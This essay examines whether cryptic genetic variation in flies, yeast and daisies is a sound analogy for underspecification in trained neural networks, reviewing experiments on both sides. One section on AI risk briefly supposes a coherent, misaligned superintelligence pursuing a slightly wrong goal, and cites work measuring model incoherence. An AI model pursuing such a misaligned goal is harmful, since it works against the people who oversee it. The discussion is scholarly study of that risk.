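# Hidden genetic variation and neural networks in unfamiliar conditions: how far the analogy holds

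## The argument from buffered organisms to trained networks

Cryptic genetic variation consists of genetic differences that have little or no effect in a population's usual conditions but produce heritable differences in rare or new ones. Biologists have written about this hidden variation since the 1940s, mainly because it could help a population adapt when its surroundings change. Neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI systems, are also shaped by a limited range of past conditions. By analogy, they too may carry differences that nobody can observe in those conditions, and they may behave erratically outside them. This inference depends on particular causes, which networks may or may not share with organisms.

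### Hidden variation in fruit flies

An organism's genotype is the set of gene variants it carries. Its phenotype is the set of traits it develops, from wing shape to behavior. Natural selection acts on phenotypes. Under stabilizing selection, which affects many traits, individuals with an intermediate value leave more offspring than those above or below it. This makes the members of a population look alike without making their genotypes alike, since many genotypes can lead to one phenotype. According to *The Diversity Paradox* (2011), neutral mutations keep accumulating while individuals become more similar in their traits, and a change of environment can then turn those mutations into visible diversity.

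The classic demonstration comes from *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (Waddington, 1953). C. H. Waddington, a geneticist in Edinburgh, worked with a wild strain of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. In normal conditions, every fly of this strain had an intact posterior crossvein, a short vein that links two of the long veins in the wing. Waddington heated pupae to 40 °C for four hours, roughly a day after the pupal case had formed. Of the 2,213 adults that emerged, 747 (33.8 percent) had a broken or missing crossvein.

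Waddington then bred two lines, heating the pupae in each generation. He bred the first only from "crossveinless" flies and the second only from flies whose wings had stayed normal despite the heat. After 23 generations, the heat shock produced the defect in 97 percent of the first line and 14 percent of the second. The second line's rate had fallen to 7 percent by generation 16, climbed back to 27 percent, and fallen again, which he could not readily explain. In every generation he also raised some of the first line's offspring without heat. All of these had normal wings until generation 14, when a few crossveinless flies appeared. He used such flies to breed lines in which 67 to 95 percent lacked a normal crossvein at an ordinary 25 °C. He named the process genetic assimilation.

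Waddington concluded that the responsible gene variants had been in the stock all along. Selection had an effect at once, and crosses traced the trait to many genes on several chromosomes, so new mutations could account for the result only if a good number of them had arisen at nearly the same time in many flies. He suggested that the variants' effects add up, but that in the original stock they never reached a crucial threshold. Let S be the sum of a fly's small genetic contributions toward a broken vein, and T the level at which the vein fails. At 25 °C, no fly in the original stock has S above T. Heat in effect lowers T, and a third of the flies now exceed it. Breeding from that third raises S each generation, until some flies exceed the original T without heat.

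Waddington thought the variants had stayed hidden because development of the normal wing was canalized. Buffering is any property of an organism that keeps a trait constant despite genetic or environmental disturbance, whether or not it evolved for that purpose. Canalization is buffering that has evolved under selection. He held that this protection kept small disturbances from affecting the wing, but that the heat shock was too large for it to absorb. (In the 1953 paper, he used "stabilising selection" only for the selection that builds such protection, and called the removal of deviant individuals "normalising".) His results can also be explained without canalization. A variant can stay hidden simply because its effect depends on temperature, and then its frequency changes only through genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies from one generation to the next.

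Genome sequencing has since supported the claim that the trait comes mainly from gene variants already present in the ancestors. Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025), in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, repeated the experiment with a related defect, extra wing veins. In a population mixed from four inbred lines, extra veins persisted without heat from the eighth generation. When the lines were tested separately, the veins persisted without heat in one and never did in another, while the other two lines died out under the repeated heating. New mutations can also contribute. Genes to Genomes, the blog of the Genetics Society of America, describes a repetition of Waddington's work in which mutations that arose during the experiment produced the effect.

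Impairing a single protein, Hsp90, can also expose hidden variation. Hsp90 helps many other proteins reach and keep their working shape, including several that guide development. In *Hsp90 as a capacitor for morphological evolution*, Rutherford and Lindquist (1998) impaired it in flies by mutation or with a drug. Abnormalities then appeared in nearly every adult structure, and which ones appeared depended on the flies' genetic background. They called Hsp90 a capacitor because, in their interpretation, it stores variation and releases it under stress. Later experiments have cast doubt on part of this interpretation. In traits that vary by degrees, biologists track such a release as a rise in additive genetic variance, the part of a trait's inherited variation that comes from adding up the separate effects of gene variants.

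### How a network acquires its behavior

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. To train it, designers collect example inputs and choose a loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones. If f(x; w) is the output for input x under weights w, the average loss over n examples is

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ ),

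where yᵢ is the desired output for example i and ℓ is the penalty for missing it. Gradient descent lowers this number by computing the slope of L with respect to every weight and moving all the weights a small step downhill: w ← w − η∇L(w), with η the size of the step. Training repeats the step a great many times.

The weights start at random values, and the training program usually takes the examples in random order. A number called the random seed fixes the starting weights, the data order or both. Two training runs that differ only in their seeds end with different weights. Inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution if they don't. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use, as when a classifier trained on daytime photographs is used on photographs taken at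 night.

### Five premises and a conclusion

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection acts only on effects that gene variants express in the usual conditions.
2. Genetic differences without such effects therefore persist and build up.
3. New conditions bring those differences to expression, so that individuals that looked alike diverge, mostly for the worse.
4. Training, too, acts only on a network's outputs for the training inputs.
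5. Trained networks therefore carry hidden differences of the same kind.

Conclusion: trained networks will behave erratically in novel situations, and not as coherent pursuers of a goal.

No published text appears to set out all five steps of the argument together, but its parts are in print, and some are considerably stronger than others.

The first two premises follow almost from logic alone. A variant that changes nothing about its bearer cannot change how many offspring the bearer leaves, and without selection, mutation keeps adding such variants while drift removes them only haphazardly. Waddington's flies support the first half of the third premise, but not the phrase "mostly for the worse". Waddington saw no reason to think a missing crossvein was useful in the heat, but he had picked that trait arbitrarily from several deformities that the treatment produced. The general reason to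 expect harm is that the hidden variants have never undergone selection in the new conditions, and an untested change to a working body is more likely to harm than to help. Only experiments can settle how often it harms.

Premise 4 follows from the formula for the loss. The weights enter L only through the outputs on the training inputs, so a change of weights that leaves all of those outputs as they were leaves L as it was, and gradient descent has no slope to follow in that direction. (Some recipes add a penalty on the weights themselves, which weakens the premise.)

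The fifth premise takes the argument from biology to machine learning, and the literature divides here. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on other inputs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports a matching pattern, in which runs of the same training recipe perform almost equally in-distribution but vary more under distribution shift. Machine-learning researchers call it underspecification when a training recipe can produce many such models. On this reading, a whole trained network corresponds to a fly, and a set of training runs corresponds to the fly population.

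Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, instead treat the random starting weights of a single network as the pool of variation, and gradient descent as the selection that amplifies useful patterns and diminishes the rest. They add that ordinary training generates no new variation on top of what the network has already learned. If that comparison is right, the hidden differences are inside one model, and premise 2 has no equivalent of the steady supply of mutations that makes differences build up in organisms.

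The closest published comparison rejects premise 5 outright. Ng and Kinjo (2022), in *Computational Modelling of Plasticity-Led Evolution*, review simulations in which the genotype is a table of numbers G, each entry giving the effect of one gene on another. The activity of gene i at the next step of development is

gᵢ(s+1) = σ( Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ gⱼ(s) ),

where σ switches the gene on or off, and the pattern on which the activities settle counts as the adult phenotype. The same equation describes a recurrent neural network, one that feeds its outputs back in as inputs, with G as the weights. In one of the simulations, populations that were more robust to mutation held more varied genotypes, and showed a wider range of phenotypes after a large environmental change. Networks can therefore accumulate cryptic variation when mutation and selection shape them. Ng and Kinjo nevertheless deny that machine learning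 has anything analogous, because there, they write, weights that add nothing to performance tend to disappear for the sake of simpler models and more robust predictions. They offer this as a remark, without an experiment behind it. But if they are right, the reason cannot lie in the equation, which is the same in both cases. It has to lie in how the numbers change: by random mutation and survival in one case, by direct adjustment to reduce error in the other.

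A reader can accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion. In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, Frank (2026) treats regulatory connections as parameters, the history of selection as training data and novel environments as test data. He grants that circuits which produce the same phenotype in past environments may diverge in a new one. Yet he expects large systems to cope better with novelty than small ones. According to the theory he draws on, when very many parameter settings fit the past equally well, learning tends to reach the simple, smooth ones, and these carry over to new inputs. The existence of hidden differences therefore does not establish how large their effects will be.

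The word "erratically" could refer to two kinds of variation, which leaves another gap in the argument. A heated fly's response, such as a broken vein, depends on its genotype, and its offspring tend to respond in the same way, so the variation is between flies rather than erratic behavior in any one fly. For networks, the corresponding quantity is between-run variation, meaning differences in behavior among models from separate training runs of one recipe. Nothing in premises 1 to 3 concerns within-model variation, meaning differences among repeated outputs of one fixed model on the same input.

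### What depends on the answer

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and a utility maximizer chooses whatever gives the highest expected number. Coherence theorems are one reason to expect capable AI systems to come close to this ideal. They show that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximizing some utility function. An agent that violates the conditions can lose money for no gain. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up back where it started with less money. If training penalizes this kind of waste, the argument goes, capable systems will become coherent, and a coherent system with a slightly wrong goal could be very dangerous.

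Opponents doubt that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue its aims coherently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) points out that the fear of such a machine assumes it would be more consistent in its aims than any person or institution. An incoherent machine would pose risks closer to industrial accidents, and its faults would probably show at every stage of development instead of coming as a surprise. If the argument from organisms were sound, it would give opponents support from well-studied biology, independent of any experiment on AI systems.

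Sohl-Dickstein uses organisms differently, in a way that does not favor the argument. He asked eleven colleagues to rank 60 animals, people, institutions and machine-learning models. Some ranked them by intelligence and the others by coherence. The smarter one group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the other group judged it. But living creatures were ranked far more coherent than models judged equally intelligent. He suggests that evolution may be the reason, since it keeps an increase in intelligence only where the animal uses it to reproduce more successfully. He notes that this was a small pilot survey of opinion.

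In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured models' incoherence instead of relying on opinion. They split a model's error into bias, its consistent tendency toward a particular wrong result, and variance, its inconsistency across attempts, so that error = bias² + variance. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Because they sampled a fixed model repeatedly on the same task, they measured variation within a model, which is not the kind Waddington's flies displayed. High incoherence also does not by itself rule out danger, since a model may behave erratically and still steadily pursue a goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical forum post, describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, yet it almost always hits its target, whatever that target is.

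### When a conclusion transfers

Analogies between evolution and training are easy to draw, so we need a rule for identifying the useful ones. The rule used here is that a conclusion about organisms applies to networks only if the cause of the effect it describes has a counterpart in networks.

A trained network and a heated fly can both go wrong in new conditions for different reasons, so similar results are not enough to support the analogy. Suppose every training photograph of a cow shows it on grass, and the trained network then fails to recognize a cow on a beach. Because grass went with cows throughout the training data, every run of the recipe would learn to rely on grass and fail in the same way. This is a structural failure, an out-of-distribution failure shared by all runs. Hidden differences among individuals did not cause it, and anyone who expected the runs to fail in different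 ways, based on the fly experiments, would be wrong.

If the test shows that the cause in organisms has no counterpart in networks, organisms are no longer evidence about networks. The conclusion may still hold for another reason, and experiments on networks can establish it directly.

Four differences determine how much of the argument applies to networks. First, gradient descent adjusts all the weights of one network at every step, while selection acts on whole organisms through survival and reproduction. This is relevant to whether hidden differences persist. Second, developers often deploy a single trained model, whereas natural populations are varied, so it is unclear what it would mean for "individuals" to diverge. Third, designers choose the training data and can broaden it, whereas fly populations don't choose their climate. Fourth, designers can train a network against disturbances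 it has not yet encountered in use. Waddington's flies had no such preparation before their first four hours at 40 °C.

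## What experiments show about organisms in new conditions

Premises 2 and 3 are about organisms, so they have to hold for organisms before anyone can apply them to networks. Discussions of hidden variation often treat three claims as one: that it exists, that evolved buffering hides it, and that new conditions generally release it. Waddington's fly experiments and their recent repetition leave little doubt that hidden variation exists. The role of buffering is much less certain than the first Hsp90 experiments suggested, and biologists who pooled the studies of new environments found no general release.

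### Hidden variation without a buffer

A heat shock or a disabled protein can make hidden genetic differences visible, but this does not show that the organism had been suppressing mutations and has now stopped. Richardson, Uppendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness*, explain why with a hypothetical gene that comes in two versions, X1 and X2. Each version makes the same number of possible mutations harmless, but not the same ones. A population in which every individual carries X1 accumulates mutations that are harmless alongside X1, because selection removes the others. If X2 replaces X1, some of the accumulated mutations start to have effects, and individuals that looked alike begin to differ. The organism is still as robust as before, because X2 makes as many mutations harmless as X1 did. Even a change that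 made the organism more robust could reveal hidden variation in this way.

When new conditions reveal hidden genetic variation, we can infer only that the old state was robust to the variants that had accumulated in it. This is almost true by definition, because selection would have acted on variants with visible effects. The revealed variation is not evidence that the old state was robust to mutations in general, including those that have yet to occur.

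Joachim Hermisson and Günter Wagner gave this point a mathematical form in *The population genetic theory of hidden variation and genetic robustness* (2004). They modeled a trait under stabilizing selection that depends on many genes, whose effects can change with the environment. In a simplified version, with one copy of each gene and effects that add up, the genetic variance is

V = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) aᵢ²,

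where pᵢ is the frequency of the rarer variant of gene i and aᵢ is the size of its effect. Selection keeps variants with large effects rare, while variants with no effect can become common.

Suppose eight genes could influence a trait. In the usual environment, four of them have an effect of 1, and selection keeps their rarer variants at a frequency of 1 percent. The other four have no effect, and their variants have drifted to 30 percent. The trait's genetic variance is 4 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.04. Now suppose a new environment reassigns the effects at random, giving an effect of 1 to two of the genes with rare variants and two of those with common ones. The variance becomes 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.44, which is eleven times as large. Four of the eight genes affect the trait in each environment, so the organism is no less robust in the new one, and the example contains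 no buffer. Hermisson and Wagner concluded that such an increase should be expected wherever the effects of genes depend on the environment or on other genes, whether or not the usual state is canalized.

The example assumes that the new environment only reshuffles the effects. If it also makes them smaller, for instance because all the organisms grow less, the variance can fall. The model explains how a release can happen without a buffer, but we need measurements to find out how often it does.

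### New mutations in yeast

To find out whether a protein buffers mutations, researchers need mutations that selection has not filtered. Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90*, used 94 lines of baker's yeast descended from a single ancestor. In an earlier experiment, researchers had restarted each line 100 times from a single colony chosen at random. Slow growers were as likely as fast ones to continue the line, so selection could do little to remove harmful mutations. Over about 2,062 generations, each line collected an average of about four single-letter changes in its DNA, and a larger number of changes in repetitive stretches. The single-letter changes show no statistical sign of selection.

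Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues grew every line with and without a low dose of geldanamycin, a drug that disables Hsp90, and photographed the cells. Software measured 132 features, such as the position of the nucleus and the angle of the bud, which the researchers condensed into 29 composite measures of cell shape. If Hsp90 buffers mutations, the drug should increase the differences between lines. Disabling Hsp90 can also make genetically identical cells more variable, so the researchers estimated the differences between lines separately from the differences among cells of one line.

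The drug instead reduced the variance between lines significantly in 7 of the 29 measures and increased it significantly in none. The other 22 changes were too small to distinguish from zero, but the median change across all 29 was clearly negative, so Hsp90 tended to amplify the effects of new mutations. Most of the mutations' dependence on Hsp90, however, was neither amplification nor buffering. The lines responded differently to the drug in 27 of the measures, but mostly by changing their order. A line with an unusually large value might end up with a small one while the overall spread stayed much the same.

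They then repeated the experiment on four collections of yeast that had lived under natural selection or in breweries: 36 ale strains, 24 strains from around the world, 18 strains of a wild relative from English soil, and 18 strains derived from those. In all four, disabling Hsp90 tended to increase the variance, as earlier studies had reported.

Selection can account for both results. Suppose 100 new mutations arise, of which 70 affect cell shape only while Hsp90 works and 30 only when it fails. Disabling Hsp90 before selection has acted silences 70 mutations and exposes 30, so variation falls. But in nature Hsp90 normally works, so selection for a standard cell shape can act only on the 70. If it removes 65 of them, disabling Hsp90 afterwards silences the remaining 5 and exposes 30, so variation rises. A biologist who examined only the surviving mutations would conclude that Hsp90 is a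 buffer, although it amplifies most of the mutations that arise. *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map* (Schell, Mullis and Ehrenreich, 2016), a commentary on the yeast experiment, accepts this explanation and proposes calling Hsp90 a "global modifier" instead.

The ancestor of the 94 lines might have been unusual, so Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues also examined 78 offspring of a cross between two distantly related strains. Selection had already acted on the individual variants in these offspring, but not on the new combinations. The drug tended to reduce variance in these offspring too. A second drug, which disables Hsp90 but has an unrelated structure, produced very similar responses in the original lines, with a median correlation of 0.95. The natural strains are far more genetically diverse than the 94 lines, but their cell shapes vary only a little more, as one would expect if selection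 had removed the variants with visible effects.

Studies of crossed plant lines had concluded that buffering by Hsp90 is common. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues reply that the abnormalities in those plants also appeared without the drug that inhibits Hsp90, though less often and in milder form. Hsp90 may therefore have been stabilizing development within each line rather than hiding differences between lines. Their own evidence is limited to cell shape in yeast, so it does not settle what Hsp90 does in plants or flies, but it does show that a release of natural variation is not enough to identify a buffer.

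Richardson and colleagues also found, for another protein, that keeping genetically identical cells alike is separate from hiding differences between genotypes. Yeast winds its DNA around several proteins, including H2A.Z, which earlier work had suggested protects cells against many kinds of disturbance. The researchers deleted the gene for H2A.Z in 79 lines from the same mutation experiment. Variation among genetically identical cells rose in all 33 of their composite measures. Variation between lines rose significantly in 4, fell in 5 and did not clearly change in the other 24. The word "erratically" can describe either kind of variation, but these results show that the two need not change together.

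Canalization, the buffering of traits against mutations, may still evolve in some circumstances. *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks* (Rünneburger and Le Rouzic, 2016) simulated populations of 5,000 individuals for 10,000 generations. Each individual had six genes that regulated one another, and selection favored an intermediate activity level in two of them. By the end, a random mutation shifted the activity of the two selected genes by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that of the other four by only about 0.004. The selected genes did become buffered when selection favored full activity or full inactivity. Stabilizing selection on a trait therefore does not guarantee that it becomes buffered. The paper adds that there is little empirical evidence of buffering against mutations evolving in real populations, particularly in species that reproduce sexually.

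The doubts about buffering don't affect premise 2, which says only that differences without effects persist. They even remove an obstacle to the analogy, because a network could carry hidden differences without a counterpart of Hsp90, as long as those differences are undetectable in training and their effects depend on the input.

### Pooled studies of new environments

Premise 3 is about new conditions in general. Individual experiments are weak evidence for it, because researchers may choose traits and treatments in which they expect a response. Riley, Oostra and Plaistow (2023), in *Does the definition of a novel environment affect the ability to detect*, therefore statistically pooled 21 studies, covering 20 species, in a meta-analysis. Each study had measured genetic variance in several traits at once in both an ancestral and a novel environment. All the measurements came from within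 one generation of the change, before selection had much time to alter the population.

These studies yielded 37 comparisons. Riley and colleagues expressed each as a standardized difference, positive if total genetic variance was higher in the novel environment. The mean was 0.02 (95 percent confidence interval −0.32 to 0.36), so they found no general increase. Correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished raised the mean to 0.28, which was still not statistically distinguishable from zero, but a modest general increase remains possible.

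Results varied widely across the comparisons. Sampling error could not explain about 96 percent of this variation, so a mean near zero does not imply that there was no effect in the individual studies. Riley and colleagues had suspected that the variation depended on the kind of novelty. They distinguished conditions entirely absent from a population's past, such as an unfamiliar food or pollutant, from unusual amounts of something familiar, such as heat, but results did not differ detectably between the two.

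The results did depend on how researchers measured genetic variance. In the 16 comparisons that isolated additive genetic variance, the mean was −0.45, with an interval from −0.86 to −0.04, which indicates a decrease in novel environments. The other 21 used a broader measure that also includes parental influences and interactions between gene variants. Their mean was 0.40, but the interval, from −0.18 to 0.98, included zero. A release should raise additive variance, so the decrease is especially hard to reconcile with premise 3. Its cause is unknown, though Riley and colleagues suggest that stress may push different genotypes toward a common response.

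*Natural selection mediated by seasonal time constraints increases the alignment between evolvability* (Johansson, Watts and colleagues, 2021) reports that a 2019 meta-analysis by Daniel Noble and colleagues found no overall effect of novelty on total genetic variation. Johansson and colleagues tested novelty directly in a damselfly, *Lestes sponsa*. They raised larvae from northern Sweden and from Poland under the day lengths and temperatures of their own region and of the other. Whether the conditions were new to a population had no detectable effect on the pattern of genetic variation in its size, weight, wing length and development time. However, the northern conditions themselves, which signal a short growing season, increased genetic variation along the combination of traits in which northern and southern populations differ.

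### Two daisies on Mount Etna

A field experiment in Sicily shows how much the answer can depend on the trait and the place. Two closely related daisies live on Mount Etna, *Senecio chrysanthemifolius* on roadsides and other disturbed ground low on the mountain, and *Senecio aethnensis* on lava flows above 2,000 meters. Greg Walter and colleagues crossed plants within each species to produce 108 families of the low-elevation daisy and 94 of the high-elevation one. In spring 2019 they planted 19,232 seeds at 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 meters, so that each species grew in its own habitat, in the other's, and at heights in between. In most cases they planted 25 seeds from each family at each height, and they glued every seed to a toothpick to track it individually. They compared related plants to estimate how much of the variation at each height was additive and genetic.

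In *Environmental effects on genetic variance are likely to constrain adaptation*, Walter, Monro and colleagues (2024) measured five leaf traits in 6,454 seedlings of two daisy species, one from high elevations and one from low, growing at different heights on a mountain. Genetic variance in these traits tended to be lowest toward the top in both species. The high-elevation daisy therefore showed more variance when moved to unfamiliar, lower ground. Along the combination of leaf traits in which its genotypes differed most, the estimated variance was 0.015 at 2,000 meters and 0.051 at 500 meters. The low-elevation daisy showed less variance on unfamiliar, higher ground, with the corresponding estimate falling from 0.053 at 500 meters to 0.024 at 2,000. The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap, and many seedlings at the higher sites died before anyone could measure their leaves. Still, the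 height of the site appears to have mattered more than whether it was new to the species. Taken alone, the results for the high-elevation daisy would support premise 3, and those for the low-elevation daisy would count against it.

Higher genetic variance also did not mean more variance in the directions that selection favored. At the three lower sites, less than a quarter of the maximum genetic variance available in the high-elevation daisy's leaves lay in the favored direction. The daisy had more variance in those same directions at its home site.

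Two years later, Walter, Monro and colleagues (2026), in *Increased adaptive potential in novel environments can be predicted from genetic variance*, reported on two other traits from the same planting: survival to the end of summer, and development time, the number of days a seedling took to produce ten leaves. They expected genetic variance in both traits to rise at the unfamiliar elevations. Variance in survival did rise, from near zero at each species' native elevation to a higher level in the other species' habitat. Variance in development time fell instead. It was more than twice as high within the native range as at the edge of the range or beyond it, where it was close to zero. The decrease was clear in the low-elevation daisy but only marginally significant in the high-elevation one.

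Lower survival may explain part of the increase in survival variance, because Walter and colleagues divide the variance by the square of average survival. Halving the average would quadruple the figure even if the absolute variance stayed the same. But when they shuffled the survival records among families, the estimates at the novel elevations fell below the real ones, so genetic differences did exist there. The estimates for development time leave out seedlings that died before producing ten leaves. If those deaths removed the slowest or fastest genotypes, the survivors could look more alike than the original families were. Walter and colleagues think this could matter mainly for the low-elevation daisy, because most of the other species' deaths at low elevations came after the seedlings were established.

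Results from two species and two traits suggest that new environments may release genetic variance more readily in traits that directly determine reproductive success, such as survival, than in traits that affect it indirectly. This is too little evidence to establish a rule, but such a rule would help explain why meta-analyses dominated by other kinds of traits find so little release of variance.

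Families that developed faster at home also tended to survive better in the unfamiliar habitat, whereas survival at home gave little indication of which families would survive there. The correlation with development speed was significant when Walter and colleagues compared whole families, but not in the stricter comparison that isolates additive effects. If this correlation holds up, differences that matter in new conditions can be partly visible in the old ones.

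The daisy results also bear on the phrase "mostly for the worse" in premise 3. About 75 percent of the low-elevation species' seedlings established themselves at home, compared with about 25 percent at 2,000 meters. This lower average doesn't show that differences between families grew, because a harsh site can harm every genotype alike without any hidden variation, which would resemble a structural failure in networks. Variation between genotypes determines which of them suffer more. Riley and colleagues point out that newly revealed variation may speed up adaptation if some of it is useful, or push a declining population closer to collapse if most of it is harmful. The studies they pooled measured how much variation there was, but not how often it was harmful.

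### Stress and novelty

Stressful conditions are different from novel ones, though researchers often treat them as interchangeable. A condition is stressful if it lowers survival or reproduction compared with the best conditions the population encounters. It is novel if the population has rarely or never encountered it. Winter is a familiar stress for many plants, while an island with plenty of food and no predators may be novel but not stressful.

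In the theory of hidden variation, genetic variants can accumulate unseen only if the conditions that reveal them have been rare. A population that regularly goes through the same hardship exposes its variants to selection each time, and selection can remove the harmful ones. Stress could also affect variation, whether or not the conditions are new. It may increase variation by overwhelming whatever keeps development steady, or reduce it by triggering a general emergency response that makes different genotypes more alike.

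Most experiments cannot separate the effects of novelty from those of stress. Waddington's four hours at 40 °C were both unusual and damaging, and the unfamiliar elevations also reduced the daisies' survival. Riley and colleagues wanted to compare stressful with harmless novelty but had too few harmless cases. They report that the earlier meta-analysis by Noble and colleagues did not find that stress changed the effect of novelty on additive genetic variance. Evidence about novelty without stress is therefore scarce. This limits what the biology can tell us about networks, because distribution shift exposes a network to unfamiliar inputs without damaging it the way heat damages a pupa.

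Premise 2 thus holds for organisms, even without an evolved buffer. Premise 3 needs to be narrowed to the claim that some new conditions reveal some hidden differences in some traits. Individuals may then become more or less alike, and knowing that the conditions are new isn't enough to predict which will happen, or by how much. These findings are a reason to look for hidden differences among trained networks, but they can't be used to predict how large the effects of those differences will be.

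## Identically trained networks that diverge on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can look for hidden differences among networks more directly than biologists can among flies. They train several networks with the same recipe, changing only the random seed, and compare them on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The networks often score almost equally on the familiar inputs but clearly differ on the unfamiliar ones. This pattern is called underspecification, and it is machine learning's closest counterpart to cryptic genetic variation.

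### Equal scores, different predictors

The training loss is an average over the training examples. Designers care more about a network's risk, the loss to expect on a new example from the same source. For a predictor f and a source, or distribution, P, the risk is

R_P(f) = E[ ℓ( f(x), y ) ],

where E stands for the average over all examples (x, y) that P could produce. In practice, designers estimate the risk on held-out examples, which they keep back from training. Now take one training recipe and collect every predictor that it could return, under any seed, with a risk within a small margin ε of the lowest:

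F = { f : the recipe can return f, and R_P(f) ≤ R_min + ε }.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. Designers often treat these predictors as interchangeable. This is harmless as long as inputs come from the same distribution P as the held-out data, but under another distribution Q, the predictors' risks R_Q(f) may differ widely.

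The members of F can diverge out-of-distribution only if they compute different functions, and different weights do not guarantee this. Swapping two units in one layer, together with their connections, changes a network's weights but leaves its output the same for every possible input. No distribution shift could reveal such a difference, just as no environment can reveal a mutation that never affects the organism.

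The terms of the genetic case then have these counterparts:

| Cryptic genetic variation | Underspecification |
|---|---|
| A fly's genotype | The weights at the end of a training run |
| The fly population | A set of runs of one recipe |
| The population's usual conditions | The training distribution P |
| Nearly identical traits in those conditions | Nearly equal risk on P |
| A rare or new environment | A shifted distribution Q |
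| Added genetic variance in the trait | Added variance between runs in R_Q(f) |

The match is loosest in the fourth row. All of Waddington's unheated flies had an intact crossvein, whereas networks with equal risk can still disagree about particular inputs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. About 36 percent of them recognized one particular test image, and about 61 percent recognized another. Errors on different images were almost independent and averaged out, so the networks made different mistakes in-distribution but barely differed in true accuracy. Comparing their answers image by image would have revealed these differences without any change of conditions.

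A training recipe may also never return some of the predictors that would fit the data. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, therefore define a "degree of underspecification" over all the networks an architecture can represent. It is the share of these networks, by volume, that belongs to the largest set whose members all fit the training and validation data but disagree with one another out-of-distribution. They note that different starting weights do not always produce significantly different models. To find the alternatives, they added a penalty that pushes networks trained side by side to rely on different features of the input. On a task that involved answering questions about pictures, they obtained three networks that gave the same answers to most training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the image.

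Geneticists draw a similar distinction between variants that could exist and those a population carries. Only the variants already present can immediately affect how the population responds to a new environment. For the same reason, a definition based on the networks that the training recipe produces is more useful for predicting how retrained networks will differ.

### An epidemic model with two unknowns

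D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a standard model of epidemics, which is far simpler than a neural network. It divides N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average length of an infection in days. Early in an epidemic, S/N is close to 1, so the second equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this rate, but any values of β and D that give the same rate fit those counts equally well.

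The height of the peak depends on something else. Infections stop rising when dI/dt reaches zero, which happens when S/N has fallen to 1/(βD). Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating from the start of the epidemic gives the share of the population infected at that moment:

I_max/N = 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD).

Suppose early cases grow at a rate of 0.1 per day, which doubles them about every seven days. One explanation is a very contagious disease with short infections (β = 1.1, D = 1). Then β − 1/D = 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 and βD = 1.1, so about 0.4 percent of the population is infected at the peak. Another is a less contagious disease with long infections (β = 0.15, D = 20). The growth rate is again 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1, but βD = 3, so about 30 percent is infected at the peak. In a city of a million people, the forecasts for the peak are roughly 4,000 and 300,000 simultaneous infections.

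A forecaster who fits the model by gradient descent will get one of the many pairs that match the growth rate, and which one depends partly on the starting values. More case counts from the same early weeks would hardly help, because the two curves separate clearly only once enough people have caught the disease to slow its spread. The forecaster could instead measure how long patients stay infectious, which would help right away because it determines D.

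### Failures that all runs share

Networks can also fail on unfamiliar inputs for structural reasons, which D'Amour and colleagues contrast with underspecification. In the case of the cows on grass, for example, the training data reward the wrong cue, so every predictor in F relies on it.

In an underspecified failure, F contains some predictors that can recognize a cow on a beach and some that cannot. This could happen if grass and the animal's shape predicted the label equally well. Some runs might then rely on grass and others on shape, and the designer could not tell them apart by their scores on ordinary photographs. Only this kind of failure resembles cryptic variation. Repeated training can distinguish it from a structural failure, since a structural failure lowers the average of all runs, while underspecification widens the spread around that average.

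Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, produced both outcomes in one task by changing the training data. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions. A simple rule, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, works for sentences such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". The correct English rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules agree on every question in the training data, but not on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", for which the simple rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A model that learns the simple rule therefore scores 100 percent in-distribution and 0 percent on sentences where the rules disagree.

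The training data could also include statements that the model only had to copy. Qin and colleagues varied these statements and trained 50 runs on each version of the data. All runs scored 100 percent in-distribution. All 50 runs failed to learn the correct rule when none of the copied statements contained a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", but most runs learned it when all of the statements did. With some mixtures, the runs that settled on a rule split into a group with accuracy near 100 percent on the unfamiliar sentences and a group near 0. Other runs never settled, and their accuracy on these sentences kept swinging during training while their in-distribution accuracy stayed perfect.

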